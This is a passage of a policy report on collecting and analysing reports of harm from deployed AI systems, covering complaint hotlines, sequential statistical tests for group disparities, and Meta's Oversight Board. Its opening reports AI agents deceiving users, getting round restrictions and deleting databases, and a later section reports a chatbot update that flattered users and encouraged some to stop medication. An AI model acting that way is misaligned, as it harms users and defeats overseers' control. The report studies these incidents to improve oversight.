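The counts are better evidence that a behaviour happens at all. The Observatory found agents deceiving users and getting round restrictions in ordinary work. This matters because critics of scheming research had argued that laboratory tests were artificial and sometimes pushed models into bad behaviour. Most of the incidents did little lasting harm. In the more severe cases, such as deleted databases and an infrastructure outage, Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the agent may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

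### A hotline for state attorneys general

With a hotline, the person harmed chooses to report and knows who will receive the report. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes one for US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. The hotline would be a website. Ideally all 50 states would share it, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General, so that all consumers would report in one place and answer the same questions.

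Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks headlines and moving anecdotes influence AI policy too much. He would therefore invite people to report good and neutral experiences as well as complaints, though he admits that those who write in may still not represent the public. Including good experiences might make the collection less negative, but it would not show how many people use a product without ever writing in.

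Frazier expects attorneys general to use the reports for guidance and enforcement, legislators to use them when deciding whether a new law is necessary, and companies to use them to improve products. He does not say who would reply to the consumer. He wants staff to check submissions for fakes, but gives no rule for which ones they should escalate. At a minimum, they would need to refer anyone in immediate danger to the emergency services. An enforcement lawyer should see repeated reports of the same harm, or any sign that a company knew of it, while a report of a single bad answer could go to the company.

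Frazier would promise consumers that no personal information will appear in summaries or public documents. That promise doesn't cover what the hotline shares with companies. A company often needs the conversation itself to find a flaw, and a conversation with a chatbot may include the user's name, illness or debts. The hotline would have to ask permission before passing it on and tell people whether their state's public-records law could expose a complaint. Frazier calls such details critical but argues against letting them delay the launch. That seems reasonable for a website that collects opinions about AI products, but people reporting an injury or a breakdown need to know who will read their story before they send it.

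### Running a social media line at a mid-sized company

Suppose the home-goods retailer whose chatbot recommended mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner has 500 employees, and a small team already answers its customers on social media. The team could also watch for AI failures, but it should not copy the Observatory's filter, which removes ordinary errors, posts without an image or chat link, and posts by people who seem paranoid. These exclusions are sensible in a study of scheming, but they could make the retailer miss its most urgent reports. The chatbot's cleaning advice was an ordinary error. A customer in hospital may post one angry line without a screenshot, and a person whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may sound paranoid.

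The retailer can keep weak reports because it can check them against its own chat logs, which the Observatory cannot access. If the logs are complete, a faked screenshot will not match any chat in them.

**Monitoring hours.** If 60 posts a day mention the chatbot and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes two hours a day. The retailer should count its real mentions for a month before hiring anyone. Watching for dangerous posts whenever they might appear takes far longer. Twelve hours a day, all week, is 84 hours, or more than two full-time jobs if the staff did nothing else. Round-the-clock cover is 168 hours and needs about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. It is cheaper for the existing team to watch during the day and for software to watch at night, phoning an on-call manager when a post combines the company's name with a word such as "hospital", "poison"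 or "suicide". The software will miss some posts, so someone should read the night's mentions first thing in the morning.

Staff should move the complaint to a private channel by replying once in public with a link to a short form on the retailer's own website. Fraudsters sometimes use imitation support accounts to answer complaints, so customers need an address they can recognise, and staff should never ask for order numbers or phone numbers in public. The form can ask when the conversation took place, which account the customer used and whether anyone was hurt. Staff can later fill in a structured report, such as FLARE-AI's. They should not ask the customer to delete the post, and a refund must not depend on its deletion.

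**Keeping evidence.** Authors delete posts, sometimes within the hour, so staff should save the text, images, web address and time before they reply. They should also stop any automatic deletion of the matching chat log. The Observatory removes usernames before anyone examines a post, but the retailer must be able to contact the author. It should therefore keep the name in a separate file that only a few people can open, and delete the name once the case is closed and no legal duty requires keeping it.

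**Emergencies.** If someone seems about to harm themselves, an employee should reply personally and immediately, without waiting for a form. The reply should give a crisis line, such as 988 in the US, which takes calls and texts. The employee should also use the platform's self-harm reporting tool, and call emergency services if the danger looks immediate and the post reveals who or where the person is. Support staff are not counsellors, so the retailer should have a mental-health organisation write these instructions and train the team before the line opens. After a poisoning, the employee should direct the customer to emergency services or a poison centre. In either case, the employee should then leave questions about screenshots for later and call the manager, who decides whether the chatbot stays online.

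**Replying publicly.** Other customers who received the same advice may be reading the thread, and a public reply can warn them before engineers have fixed the chatbot. The retailer can tell everyone never to mix bleach with ammonia-based cleaners, and to ignore the chatbot's cleaning advice for now. Its lawyers may prefer silence, since an apology can look like an admission, but the retailer can give this warning without confirming anything about the woman who was hurt. It should keep her conversation private even if she has posted part of it herself. Once the fix is in place, it should say so in the same thread.

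If a retailer prints a hashtag for complaints under its chat window, complaints will probably rise the next month even if the chatbot has improved. Managers should correct for the change in reporting before comparing the two months.

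## Turning individual reports into statistical evidence of harm

Publicity can raise the total number of complaints, but the share that comes from one group of users is often steadier. If the home-goods retailer's hashtag doubles complaints from every group, customers who write to the chatbot in Spanish still send the same share. When that share is well above their share of the chatbot's users, the Spanish answers may be worse than the English ones.

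*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Neither a customer nor the employee who reads her complaint can tell from one bad answer whether it was a fluke or part of a pattern. Reports arrive one at a time, and whoever collects them wants to know as early as possible whether the system harms some group more than others. The paper focuses mainly on discrimination, for example by a bank's loan algorithm, but a group can be defined by any characteristic the company knows for both its users and the people who report. One of the paper's examples is the batch a patient's medicine came from. For a chatbot, it could be language, app version or product category.

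### How the test works

The company first lists the groups it wants to watch. They may overlap, so one customer can count as a Spanish speaker, as a person over 65 and as a Spanish speaker over 65. For each group the company needs a reference share, which is the group's share of everyone who uses the system. (The Loss of Control Observatory could not run this test on its posts from X, because it doesn't know who uses each AI system.)

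Next, the company chooses a multiple, β. A group's share of reports is a concern if it exceeds β times the group's reference share. If Spanish speakers are 10% of users and β is 1.5, the threshold is 15% of reports. The null hypothesis, the assumption the company tries to reject, is that Spanish speakers' long-run share of reports is no more than 15%.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for monitoring reports as they arrive, because it assumes that the number of reports was fixed in advance. If a manager reruns the test after every new report, the risk of a false alarm grows each time, and one will probably occur eventually. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which keep their error rate no matter how often someone checks the results.

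The version they found most useful works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The company starts with one unit of evidence and stakes some of it on each report. It gains if the report comes from the group and loses a little if it does not:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (x − β × reference share))

Here x is 1 for a report from the group and 0 for any other report, and λ is the stake, between 0 and 1. The stake starts at zero, and a formula adjusts it after each report based on the results of earlier bets. On average, the bets break even if the group's true share is 15% and lose if it is lower. A gambler in such a game has at most a one in 20 chance of turning one unit into 20, no matter how long the game lasts. The company can therefore raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

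That error rate applies to one group. A company that watches 100 groups has 100 chances of a false alarm, so it divides the permitted error rate by 100 (the Bonferroni correction) and raises an alarm only when the evidence for a group reaches 2,000.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that Spanish speakers are 10% of users, the alarm is meant to detect when their share of reports exceeds 15%, and their true share is 30%. The best bet then multiplies the evidence by 2 for each report from a Spanish speaker (0.30 ÷ 0.15) and by about 0.82 for each other report (0.70 ÷ 0.85). If the true share were 15%, the average factor would be 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82, or about 1, so the bet is fair.

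Because the factors multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. The average gain per report is 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.7 × ln 0.82, or about 0.072. The logarithm of the 2,000 threshold is 7.6, so reaching it would take about 7.6 / 0.072, or 106, reports. About 32 of them would come from Spanish speakers, compared with about 11 if reports matched the mix of users.

The wait grows much more slowly than the number of groups being watched. Watching 1,000 groups instead of one would raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000, but would lengthen the wait only from about 42 reports to about 138.

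The figure of 106 assumes that the company knows the best bet in advance, which means knowing the true share, in which case it wouldn't need a test. A real test has to learn the stake from the reports and so needs more of them. Luck matters too, since a run of reports from other customers can delay the alarm considerably. (The cap of 1 on the stake makes only a small difference here. It changes the factors to 1.85 and 0.85 and the wait to about 107.)

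Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds what the null hypothesis allows by a safety margin. With a strict margin, the error guarantee holds from the first report. A smaller margin is reliable only after many reports have come in, so the researchers allowed no alarm before a minimum number. With the illustrative figures, their formulas give about 281 reports for the strict margin and 141 for the smaller one.

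### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

The first trial used real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database where patients, doctors and manufacturers can report possible side effects. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it together, and Bommasani and colleagues mention it, among other systems, when they propose something similar for AI. Doctors now know that COVID-19 vaccines can, in rare cases, cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. *Case Series of Myocarditis Following mRNA COVID Vaccine* counts 1,226 probable cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, a related inflammation, from about 300 million doses. Males accounted for 79% of the cases, and the median age was 24.

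Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They split people into 29 groups by age and sex, took the reference shares from CDC vaccination figures, and allowed a 10% chance of error. The table shows when each test would have raised an alarm in 2021 with β set at 2.

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
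|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Counting, strict margin | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Counting, smaller margin | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |

The betting test would have flagged young men three months before a US advisory committee reviewed the evidence on 23 June, a date given in *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2020-2021*. The test's lead over the European regulator is a few weeks, because that regulator began its review in April, according to *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*.

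The test also had the benefit of hindsight, since the researchers knew to search for myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have prompted a database manager to look for it. Doctors would then have discovered the problem, but the test would still have been useful because it would have quickly shown which age and sex groups were most at risk. The first case studies did not make that pattern clear.

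The alarm for boys came later partly because few of them could get the vaccine. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) records that the US opened vaccination to 12- to 15-year-olds only in May, so the betting test's alarm on 8 May probably reflects 16- and 17-year-olds. A company that releases a chatbot to adults first would likewise have little early evidence of harm to children.

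After an alarm, officials still have to decide what to do. The US committee decided that the benefits of vaccination outweighed the risks for adolescents and young adults, and the authorities added information about myocarditis to the fact sheets people receive before the injection.

### Mortgage refusals

The second trial used real loan decisions but simulated reports. Two journalists at The Markup, Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm when the applicant's debts were low relative to income.

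Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers tried three assumptions about which refused applicants would report. In the first, 90% of those with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, those with healthy finances reported least. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and averaged the results. The table shows how long the betting test took to raise its first alarm, with the flagged group's true risk relative to the average in brackets.

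| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 reports (1.70) | 16,425 reports (1.98) |
| Everyone refused | 519 reports (1.65) | 9,977 reports (1.89) |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 reports (1.65) | 4,629 reports (1.76) |

The groups that the test flagged really were worse off, by at least 65% on average. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait for an alarm 11 to 26 times as long, and in one of the 100 runs with mostly healthy reporters, the test had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and rerunning the test with higher values, which keeps the test statistically valid.

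The counting tests did less well. With the strict margin and β at 1.2, they took between 1,065 and 2,002 reports to flag a group. With the smaller margin they took only 60 to 85, but the flagged groups were usually less badly harmed. In one setting, the flagged groups' average risk was just 1.05 times the overall figure, though this may be a misprint, since the settings on either side gave 1.47 and 1.58.

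The main obstacle for a mid-sized deployer is the time it takes to collect enough reports. A shop that receives ten chatbot complaints a week would need about a year to collect 519. The test is better suited to a bank with millions of customers, or to a developer that pools reports from many shops, than to a single retailer.

### When some groups complain more than others

The main objection is that people differ in how willing they are to report. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has 100,000 users, and 10,000 of them write in Spanish. Both cases in the table are invented.

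| | Spanish speakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A: equal harm** | | |
| Harmed | 200 (2%) | 1,800 (2%) |
| Harmed people who report | 60% | 20% |
| Reports | 120 | 360 |
| **Case B: three times the harm** | | |
| Harmed | 600 (6%) | 1,800 (2%) |
| Harmed people who report | 10% | 40% |
| Reports | 60 | 720 |

In case A, Spanish speakers send 25% of the reports although the chatbot treats them no worse than anyone else. Perhaps a Spanish-language newspaper printed the address of the complaints form. Under the assumptions of the worked example, with β at 1.5 and 100 groups to watch, a false alarm would come after about 225 reports.

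In case B, the chatbot harms Spanish speakers at three times the rate of other customers, but the reporting form exists only in English, so they send just 7.7% of the reports despite making up 10% of users. The test would almost certainly never flag a problem, however long it ran, and a careless manager might conclude that the chatbot was safer in Spanish.

A group's over-representation among reports is its relative risk of harm multiplied by its relative readiness to report. Dai and colleagues therefore ask the company to set an upper bound, b, on how many times as readily as average any group reports a harm it has suffered. An alarm at an over-representation of β then means that the group's risk is at least β ÷ b times the average. If b is 1.25 and the alarm comes at a β of 1.75, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

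This deals with case A if the company knows b. Spanish speakers send 0.6 reports per harm and users as a whole send 0.24, so b is 2.5. An alarm at 1.5 then shows only that Spanish speakers' risk is at least 0.6 times the average, which is not evidence of extra harm. However, the company cannot determine b from reports alone, as the researchers acknowledge. The condition does not help with case B, because it limits how much a group may over-report but not how much it may under-report.

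The paper also shows how to estimate the group's harm rate. The estimate requires assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed members report, each relative to the average user. In the researchers' example, β is 1.5, unharmed members report at the average rate, and harmed members report at twice that rate. An alarm would then imply that at least half the group had been harmed. But where harm is rare, harmed people probably report at far more than twice the average rate. If 1% of all users are harmed, a tenth of them report, and nobody else does, then harmed users report at 100 times the average rate. With that reporting rate, the same alarm would imply that at least 1.5% of the group had been harmed.

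For the vaccine trial, Dai and colleagues began with a β of 2 because they assumed that people without myocarditis in any group would report it at no more than twice the average reporting rate. Strictly, an alarm at that level shows only that the group includes some real cases.

The mortgage trial is somewhat reassuring. When everyone reported, one group's readiness to report was 2.3 times the average, and when applicants with weak finances reported most, the maximum was 2.7. The flagged groups were worse off, although an alarm at 1.2 does not guarantee this under those conditions. However, the simulated applicants reported according to their finances. The researchers did not simulate a group that stays quiet because its members distrust banks or don't speak English, so the trial has little bearing on case B.

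### How uneven reporting is in practice

Evidence from vaccines suggests that a b of 1.25 would often be too optimistic. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* compared health records in the Valencia region of Spain with reports to the regional drug-safety centre. Only 27.5% of the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder, had been reported. The paper also cites earlier research in which the proportion reported ranged from 12% to 64% depending on the vaccine. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* found that reports of the syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine ranged from 0.93 to 11.59 per million doses between countries. Part of that twelvefold gap may be chance or a real difference in risk, and none of these figures compares groups of patients within one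 country. But if doctors report a disease that can paralyse people this unevenly, customers are unlikely to report bad cleaning advice consistently.

A few people can also dominate an AI company's reports. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on a tool that writes up their conversations with patients at a large US hospital system. Only 55 of 470 doctors sent any comments. They commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments, and one doctor sent 151 comments. When the researchers sorted the safety-related comments by subject, 67 of them formed a cluster on sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote in so often. The tool did make those mistakes, but the cluster is not evidence that it does worse in sleep clinics than elsewhere. The sequential test assumes that reports are independent, so a company should count each person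 once per problem before running it.

Publicity and money also change who reports. BMJ Group's *Investigation raises concerns that the system is not operating as intended* summarises an investigation that found VAERS was not meeting its own standards. Respectful Insolence's *the bmj publishes another biased investigation that promotes antivax narratives* (2023), a blog post attacking the investigation, agrees that reports overwhelmed the system early in the rollout, but points out that the government had never before advertised VAERS so heavily with each dose. Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026) reports that the US health department announced in October 2026 that it would pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries. Payment may well bring in cases that doctors used to ignore, but it will also make reports from before and after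 the change hard to compare. If some clinics claim the money more than others, their patients will appear to be harmed more often.

The choice of comparison can also hide a problem. Analysts often screen VAERS by asking whether a side effect makes up a larger share of one vaccine's reports than of the reports on all other vaccines. A CDC official described this method in a 2023 email that Senator Ron Johnson's office published. The method doesn't require knowing how many people received each vaccine, but it is open to masking, in which a large number of reports about one product raises the baseline so much that problems with another no longer stand out. *Senate Report* (Lucas, 2026) covers an interim report from Johnson's subcommittee alleging that officials ignored possible COVID-19 vaccine signals that an FDA expert had found after correcting for masking.

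Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users avoids that baseline, but a rise in another group's reports can still mask harm. If older customers send the retailer enough complaints about a confusing menu, Spanish speakers' share of all reports will drop below the alarm level even if the cleaning advice they get is as dangerous as before. Running a separate test for each kind of harm would help.

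A deployer has one advantage over a vaccine regulator: it holds the conversations. The retailer can have staff read a random sample of chats in each language, whether or not anyone complained, and count the dangerous answers. In case B, if each customer had one chat, 500 Spanish chats would contain about 30 harmful ones, compared with about ten in 500 English chats. The sample would also give a rough estimate of b. Sampling takes more work than waiting for complaints and misses harm that happens after the chat ends, but it is the only one of these checks that can find a group that is being harmed and doesn't report it.

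### Aggregated individual reporting

In June 2025 the same Berkeley research group included the test in a wider proposal, which it revised a year later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) calls for permanent reporting systems in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. FLARE-AI collects and forwards individual reports but leaves recipients to add them up. News-based databases such as AIID cover incidents from any AI system, which makes it hard to learn much about one product.

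The administrator could be the AI system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. The developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results. A hospital or retailer that licenses a model can restrict its use and press the developer for a fix. An outsider has less information and can only go to the press or the courts.

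Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond to the customer. VAERS staff instead look for side effects that are reported unusually often. Academics have found worrying patterns in the bank complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from these findings. A deployer needs to reply to people like the woman who breathed the gas and also look for patterns across reports, so that it can make the chatbot safer for other customers.

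They also describe a case in which social media aggregated individual reports. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Posts about it spread quickly on X, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions, but no comparable response followed. The researchers suspect that likes and reposts on X made the flattery look like a general fault, while the stories on Reddit looked like private tragedies. They accept that the delusions were also harder to fix, which may be enough to explain the difference.

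Software can now search such posts for slower changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. A sequential test that compared each topic with its own past frequency could have raised an alarm by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. However, someone would have had to choose those topics to monitor. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and better educated than the public, and the rise in posts about attachment could also mean that people had become more willing to write about it.

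A person still needs to check the reports. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians (2026)* describes a team that linked each of roughly a hundred comments on a medical AI tool to a record of its investigation and noted the outcome: a fix, a question to the doctor, an explanation that the tool was working as designed, a request for a new feature or a longer inquiry. A company that keeps such records can measure how many reports from each group describe real faults, and use that measurement in place of one of the test's assumptions.

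As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public system of aggregated individual reporting for AI is in mainstream use. They expect problems with organised campaigns of false reports, users who never hear of the system, and unstable funding. Charitable foundations pay for many outside audits, and several projects have closed when they could not find lasting support. A company that runs its own system has steadier funding but can withhold unwelcome results. The retailer could make that harder by publishing, before launch, the level of β that triggers an investigation, the name of the person who will lead it, and the date by which customers will hear the outcome.

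## Meta's Oversight Board: outside experts paid through a trust

A company that sets its own alarm levels also judges its own response to an alarm. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lets outsiders judge some of its decisions. The academics, lawyers, journalists and human rights advocates on its Oversight Board review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds the board through a trust instead of paying the members itself. The board deals mainly with what people post, not with what chatbots write, but it has operated since 2020, which is long enough to test whether a company can fund its own critics.

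### What the board can decide

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post must first go through Meta's own appeals process, then has 15 days to appeal to the board. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members chooses which cases to hear. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region most affected, decides each case. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) allow up to 90 days for choosing a case and set a target of another 90 days for deciding it. Urgent cases take at most 30 days.

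The ruling binds Meta unless obeying it would break the law. Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical means. This gives the board more power than OpenAI's council or the ethics board of Taser maker Axon, both of which could only advise.

A panel can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, up from the 30 days it promised when it was called Facebook (Facebook, 2020). Because Meta may reject the recommendations, it keeps control of the rule that produced the mistake, even though the board's decision on the post and its copies is final.

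Panels also depend on Meta for most of their facts. Meta must supply the post, its history and the reasons for the decision. It can refuse further requests if it thinks the panel does not reasonably need the information, or on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds.

### How members join, earn and leave

Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other members together with them. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, reports that the first 20 members were appointed in May 2020. The board now selects its own candidates for membership. A committee interviews them, the whole board votes, and the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most.

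Each member's contract sets a fee, which is paid quarterly after staff certify that the member did the work. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) forbids tying pay to how members decide. Trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, for instance by hiding a conflict of interest, and never because of a ruling. They can act on their own or at the request of two-thirds of the other members.

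These rules protect individual members well, but the trustees are a weaker point because Meta selects them. Although the trustees have legal duties to the trust and may not interfere in cases, they appoint the members and approve the budget.

### What a trust protects

The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. It owns a company that signs the members' contracts and employs the staff. Meta cannot take back the money it contributes, and the Oversight Board says the trust can spend it only on running the board.

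| Date | Meta's funding |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million to set up the trust |
| 2022 | $150 million more |
| 2024 | Pledge of at least $30 million a year for three years |
| Early 2026 | Reported cuts, with more to follow in 2027 and 2028 |
| May 2026 | A further sum, reportedly $13 million, to keep the board running through 2028 |

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* revealed the cuts. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) dates that report to 2 April. Platformer's unnamed sources said that Meta had significantly reduced the board's funding this year and might end it after 2028, and that staff expected more layoffs. It is unclear how the cut fits with the 2024 pledge, though the board may have been receiving more than the promised minimum.

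Eight weeks later, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the board had enough money to operate through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives it as $13 million, crediting Reuters. At $30 million a year, that would last about five months, so the board must also be counting on earlier contributions, a smaller budget or both.

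Because the trust pays the board's members, Meta cannot immediately stop their pay if a panel embarrasses it. But the bylaws let Meta decide on later funding, based on the trust's annual reports, and make the trustees responsible for requesting it. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the money already in the trust. It is weakest when the balance is low and the trustees are negotiating for more, because the board then has a reason to avoid embarrassing Meta.

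An endowment large enough to cover the board's spending from its investments would solve this. At an annual withdrawal rate of 4%, spending $30 million a year requires $750 million, more than two and a half times what Meta contributed in 2019 and 2022 combined.

The board has criticised Meta in public despite depending on it for money. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, for example by dropping a ban on calling gay people mentally ill. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board responded that April with 17 recommendations. The funding cuts came the following year, but Platformer attributes them to shifting priorities and the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure, and there is no evidence of retaliation. The dependence may still have softened the board's rulings. Readers cannot tell from published rulings which cases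 a worried committee passed over, or how a panel with secure funding would have worded its criticism.

Meta can also weaken the board by referring fewer cases and policy questions to it, without changing the trust. Platformer's sources said Meta had been doing this in recent months.

### Counting recommendations

MediaPost reports that the board made over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them. The board's annual report for 2024, which Social Media Today quotes, reports "implementation or progress" on 74%, a looser measure that includes work Meta has started but not finished.

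Meta's own figure is looser still, because it includes recommendations that the company may explore and then drop. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, and that it has committed to implementing 80% of them "or exploring the feasibility" of doing so.

The word "complete" should be read with the same care. An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, of which 21 are complete, 49 are in progress and 17 are long-term. Meta will give no further updates on the other two. Of the eight transparency recommendations listed as complete, Meta describes at least six as only partly implemented.

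One recommendation concerned the Meta Content Library, a database for researchers that replaced an older tool, CrowdTangle. The board wanted the library to be at least as good as CrowdTangle. To test this, it said Meta should survey a representative sample of the library's users, and at least 75% should say they could reasonably continue research in the public interest. Meta's update describes user feedback and new features but mentions no survey. Meta marked the recommendation "complete", meaning it would stop reporting on it, though it promised to keep improving the library.

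On the board's advice, Meta began sending more specific notices to users whose posts it removes after a formal government complaint. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and that Meta now notifies nearly everyone whose post it restricts under local law. These figures also come from Meta, but unlike a percentage of recommendations, they measure what happened to users.

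The board has also changed how Meta treats AI-generated content. In February 2024 it ruled on an edited video that made President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they had never said, so this crude edit did not break it. The board let the video stay up, called the rule incoherent, and recommended that Meta label altered media rather than remove it, unless the media broke another rule. Meta accepted most of this in April and began labelling AI-generated video, images and audio in May. By July it had reworded the label, "Made with AI", because it was appearing on real photographs that people had only retouched.

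### The board's interest in AI companies

Carozza (2026), in *What We're Working on Next*, says the board will press for safeguards in the design of language models and AI agents, and will work with companies besides Meta. In May he added that the board would share its lessons with AI developers. Platformer reports a more drastic option, in which the board would break with Meta and its trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies.

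The board cannot hear cases about another company's chatbot without a change to its charter, which gives it authority over content on Meta's services and no powers beyond those listed. Changing the charter takes a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Meta's agreement. Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) also limits the purpose of the trust's money to supporting a board that decides on content and advises on Facebook's content policies.

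Under the bylaws, the board can rewrite most of its internal rules by a two-thirds vote, but needs Meta's consent to change how it reviews cases. Meta can change who may appeal and what they may appeal, but must first consult the board and get the trustees' consent. Meta needs the agreement of two-thirds of the board's members to remove a power the board has under the section on Meta's commitments. Nobody may withhold consent unreasonably.

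Meta's veto makes sense as part of the original bargain, because a company is unlikely to promise to obey a body that can expand its own powers. But the veto also means that the board needs Meta's permission to judge another technology company, perhaps a competitor.

A separate organisation avoids the problem, and the trust has created one before. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* describes Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between European users and Facebook, YouTube or TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. An AI version would need its own charter, its own money and at least one AI company willing to obey it. It would also lack the legal role that the Act gave the centre, because no comparable law provides for a chatbot board.

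### From public posts to private conversations

If the home-goods retailer asked such a board to review its chatbot's advice on cleaning a bath, almost every part of Meta's procedure would need to change.

Many people can see a post, and either the person who wrote it or someone who reported it can appeal. But usually only the customer sees a chatbot's answer, and she may not know it is wrong. Meta's board does not review private messages, because its bylaws exclude WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's direct messages unless Meta decides otherwise.

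Consent would solve part of this, because the customer could agree to share her conversation with the board. The board already lets users choose whether a decision may identify them, and Meta has about three days to check each decision for personal information but cannot change its substance. But a board that sees only donated conversations has the same problem as a company that relies on complaints, because some groups will donate far more than others. The board would also need a random sample of conversations with the names removed.

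The remedy is a harder problem. Restoring a post undoes the mistake, but declaring a chatbot's answer wrong does nothing for a customer who has already breathed the gas. It also does little for the next customer, because the model writes a new answer each time. The chatbot may repeat the same dangerous advice in different words, so the retailer can't find it by searching for identical copies.

A useful ruling would have to cover the chatbot's behaviour in general. For example, the board might order the retailer to block questions about cleaning chemicals until the chatbot had answered 500 test questions safely. At Meta, such an order would be a policy recommendation, which the company may refuse. If a deployer copied Meta's division of powers, its board's rulings would be binding only on single answers, where they would achieve almost nothing. The board could only make recommendations on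 the matters that affect customers. To get the same benefit, the deployer would have to give its board more binding authority than Meta did.

Some decisions about chatbots do resemble Meta's cases. AI companies ban users, and Turner reports that the board has taken up its first review of how Meta disables accounts. A user who loses access to a chatbot knows it, has a reason to appeal, and can get the account back. Refusals are similar. A nurse who asks about overdoses and gets no answer could ask a board whether the rule behind the refusal is too strict.

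A standard case at Meta's board can take six months from appeal to ruling, and by then a deployer may have replaced the model. The retailer needs to block the bath advice within hours, so a board can't help with that. But it could later decide whether the chatbot should discuss household chemicals at all, and whether managers took the first complaints seriously enough.

### The Gujarat experiment

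No study has tested whether Meta's board would rule differently if its money came from another source. The best evidence on how payment affects independence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

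Since 1996 a court order has required many of the state's most polluting factories to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each factory in the study normally hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, about $480. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

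Under existing rules against cheating, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work, and no auditor could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules had little effect while the factory chose its auditor and could switch to a more lenient one the next year.

In two regions, the researchers took all 473 factories that appeared to need this kind of audit and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

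| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
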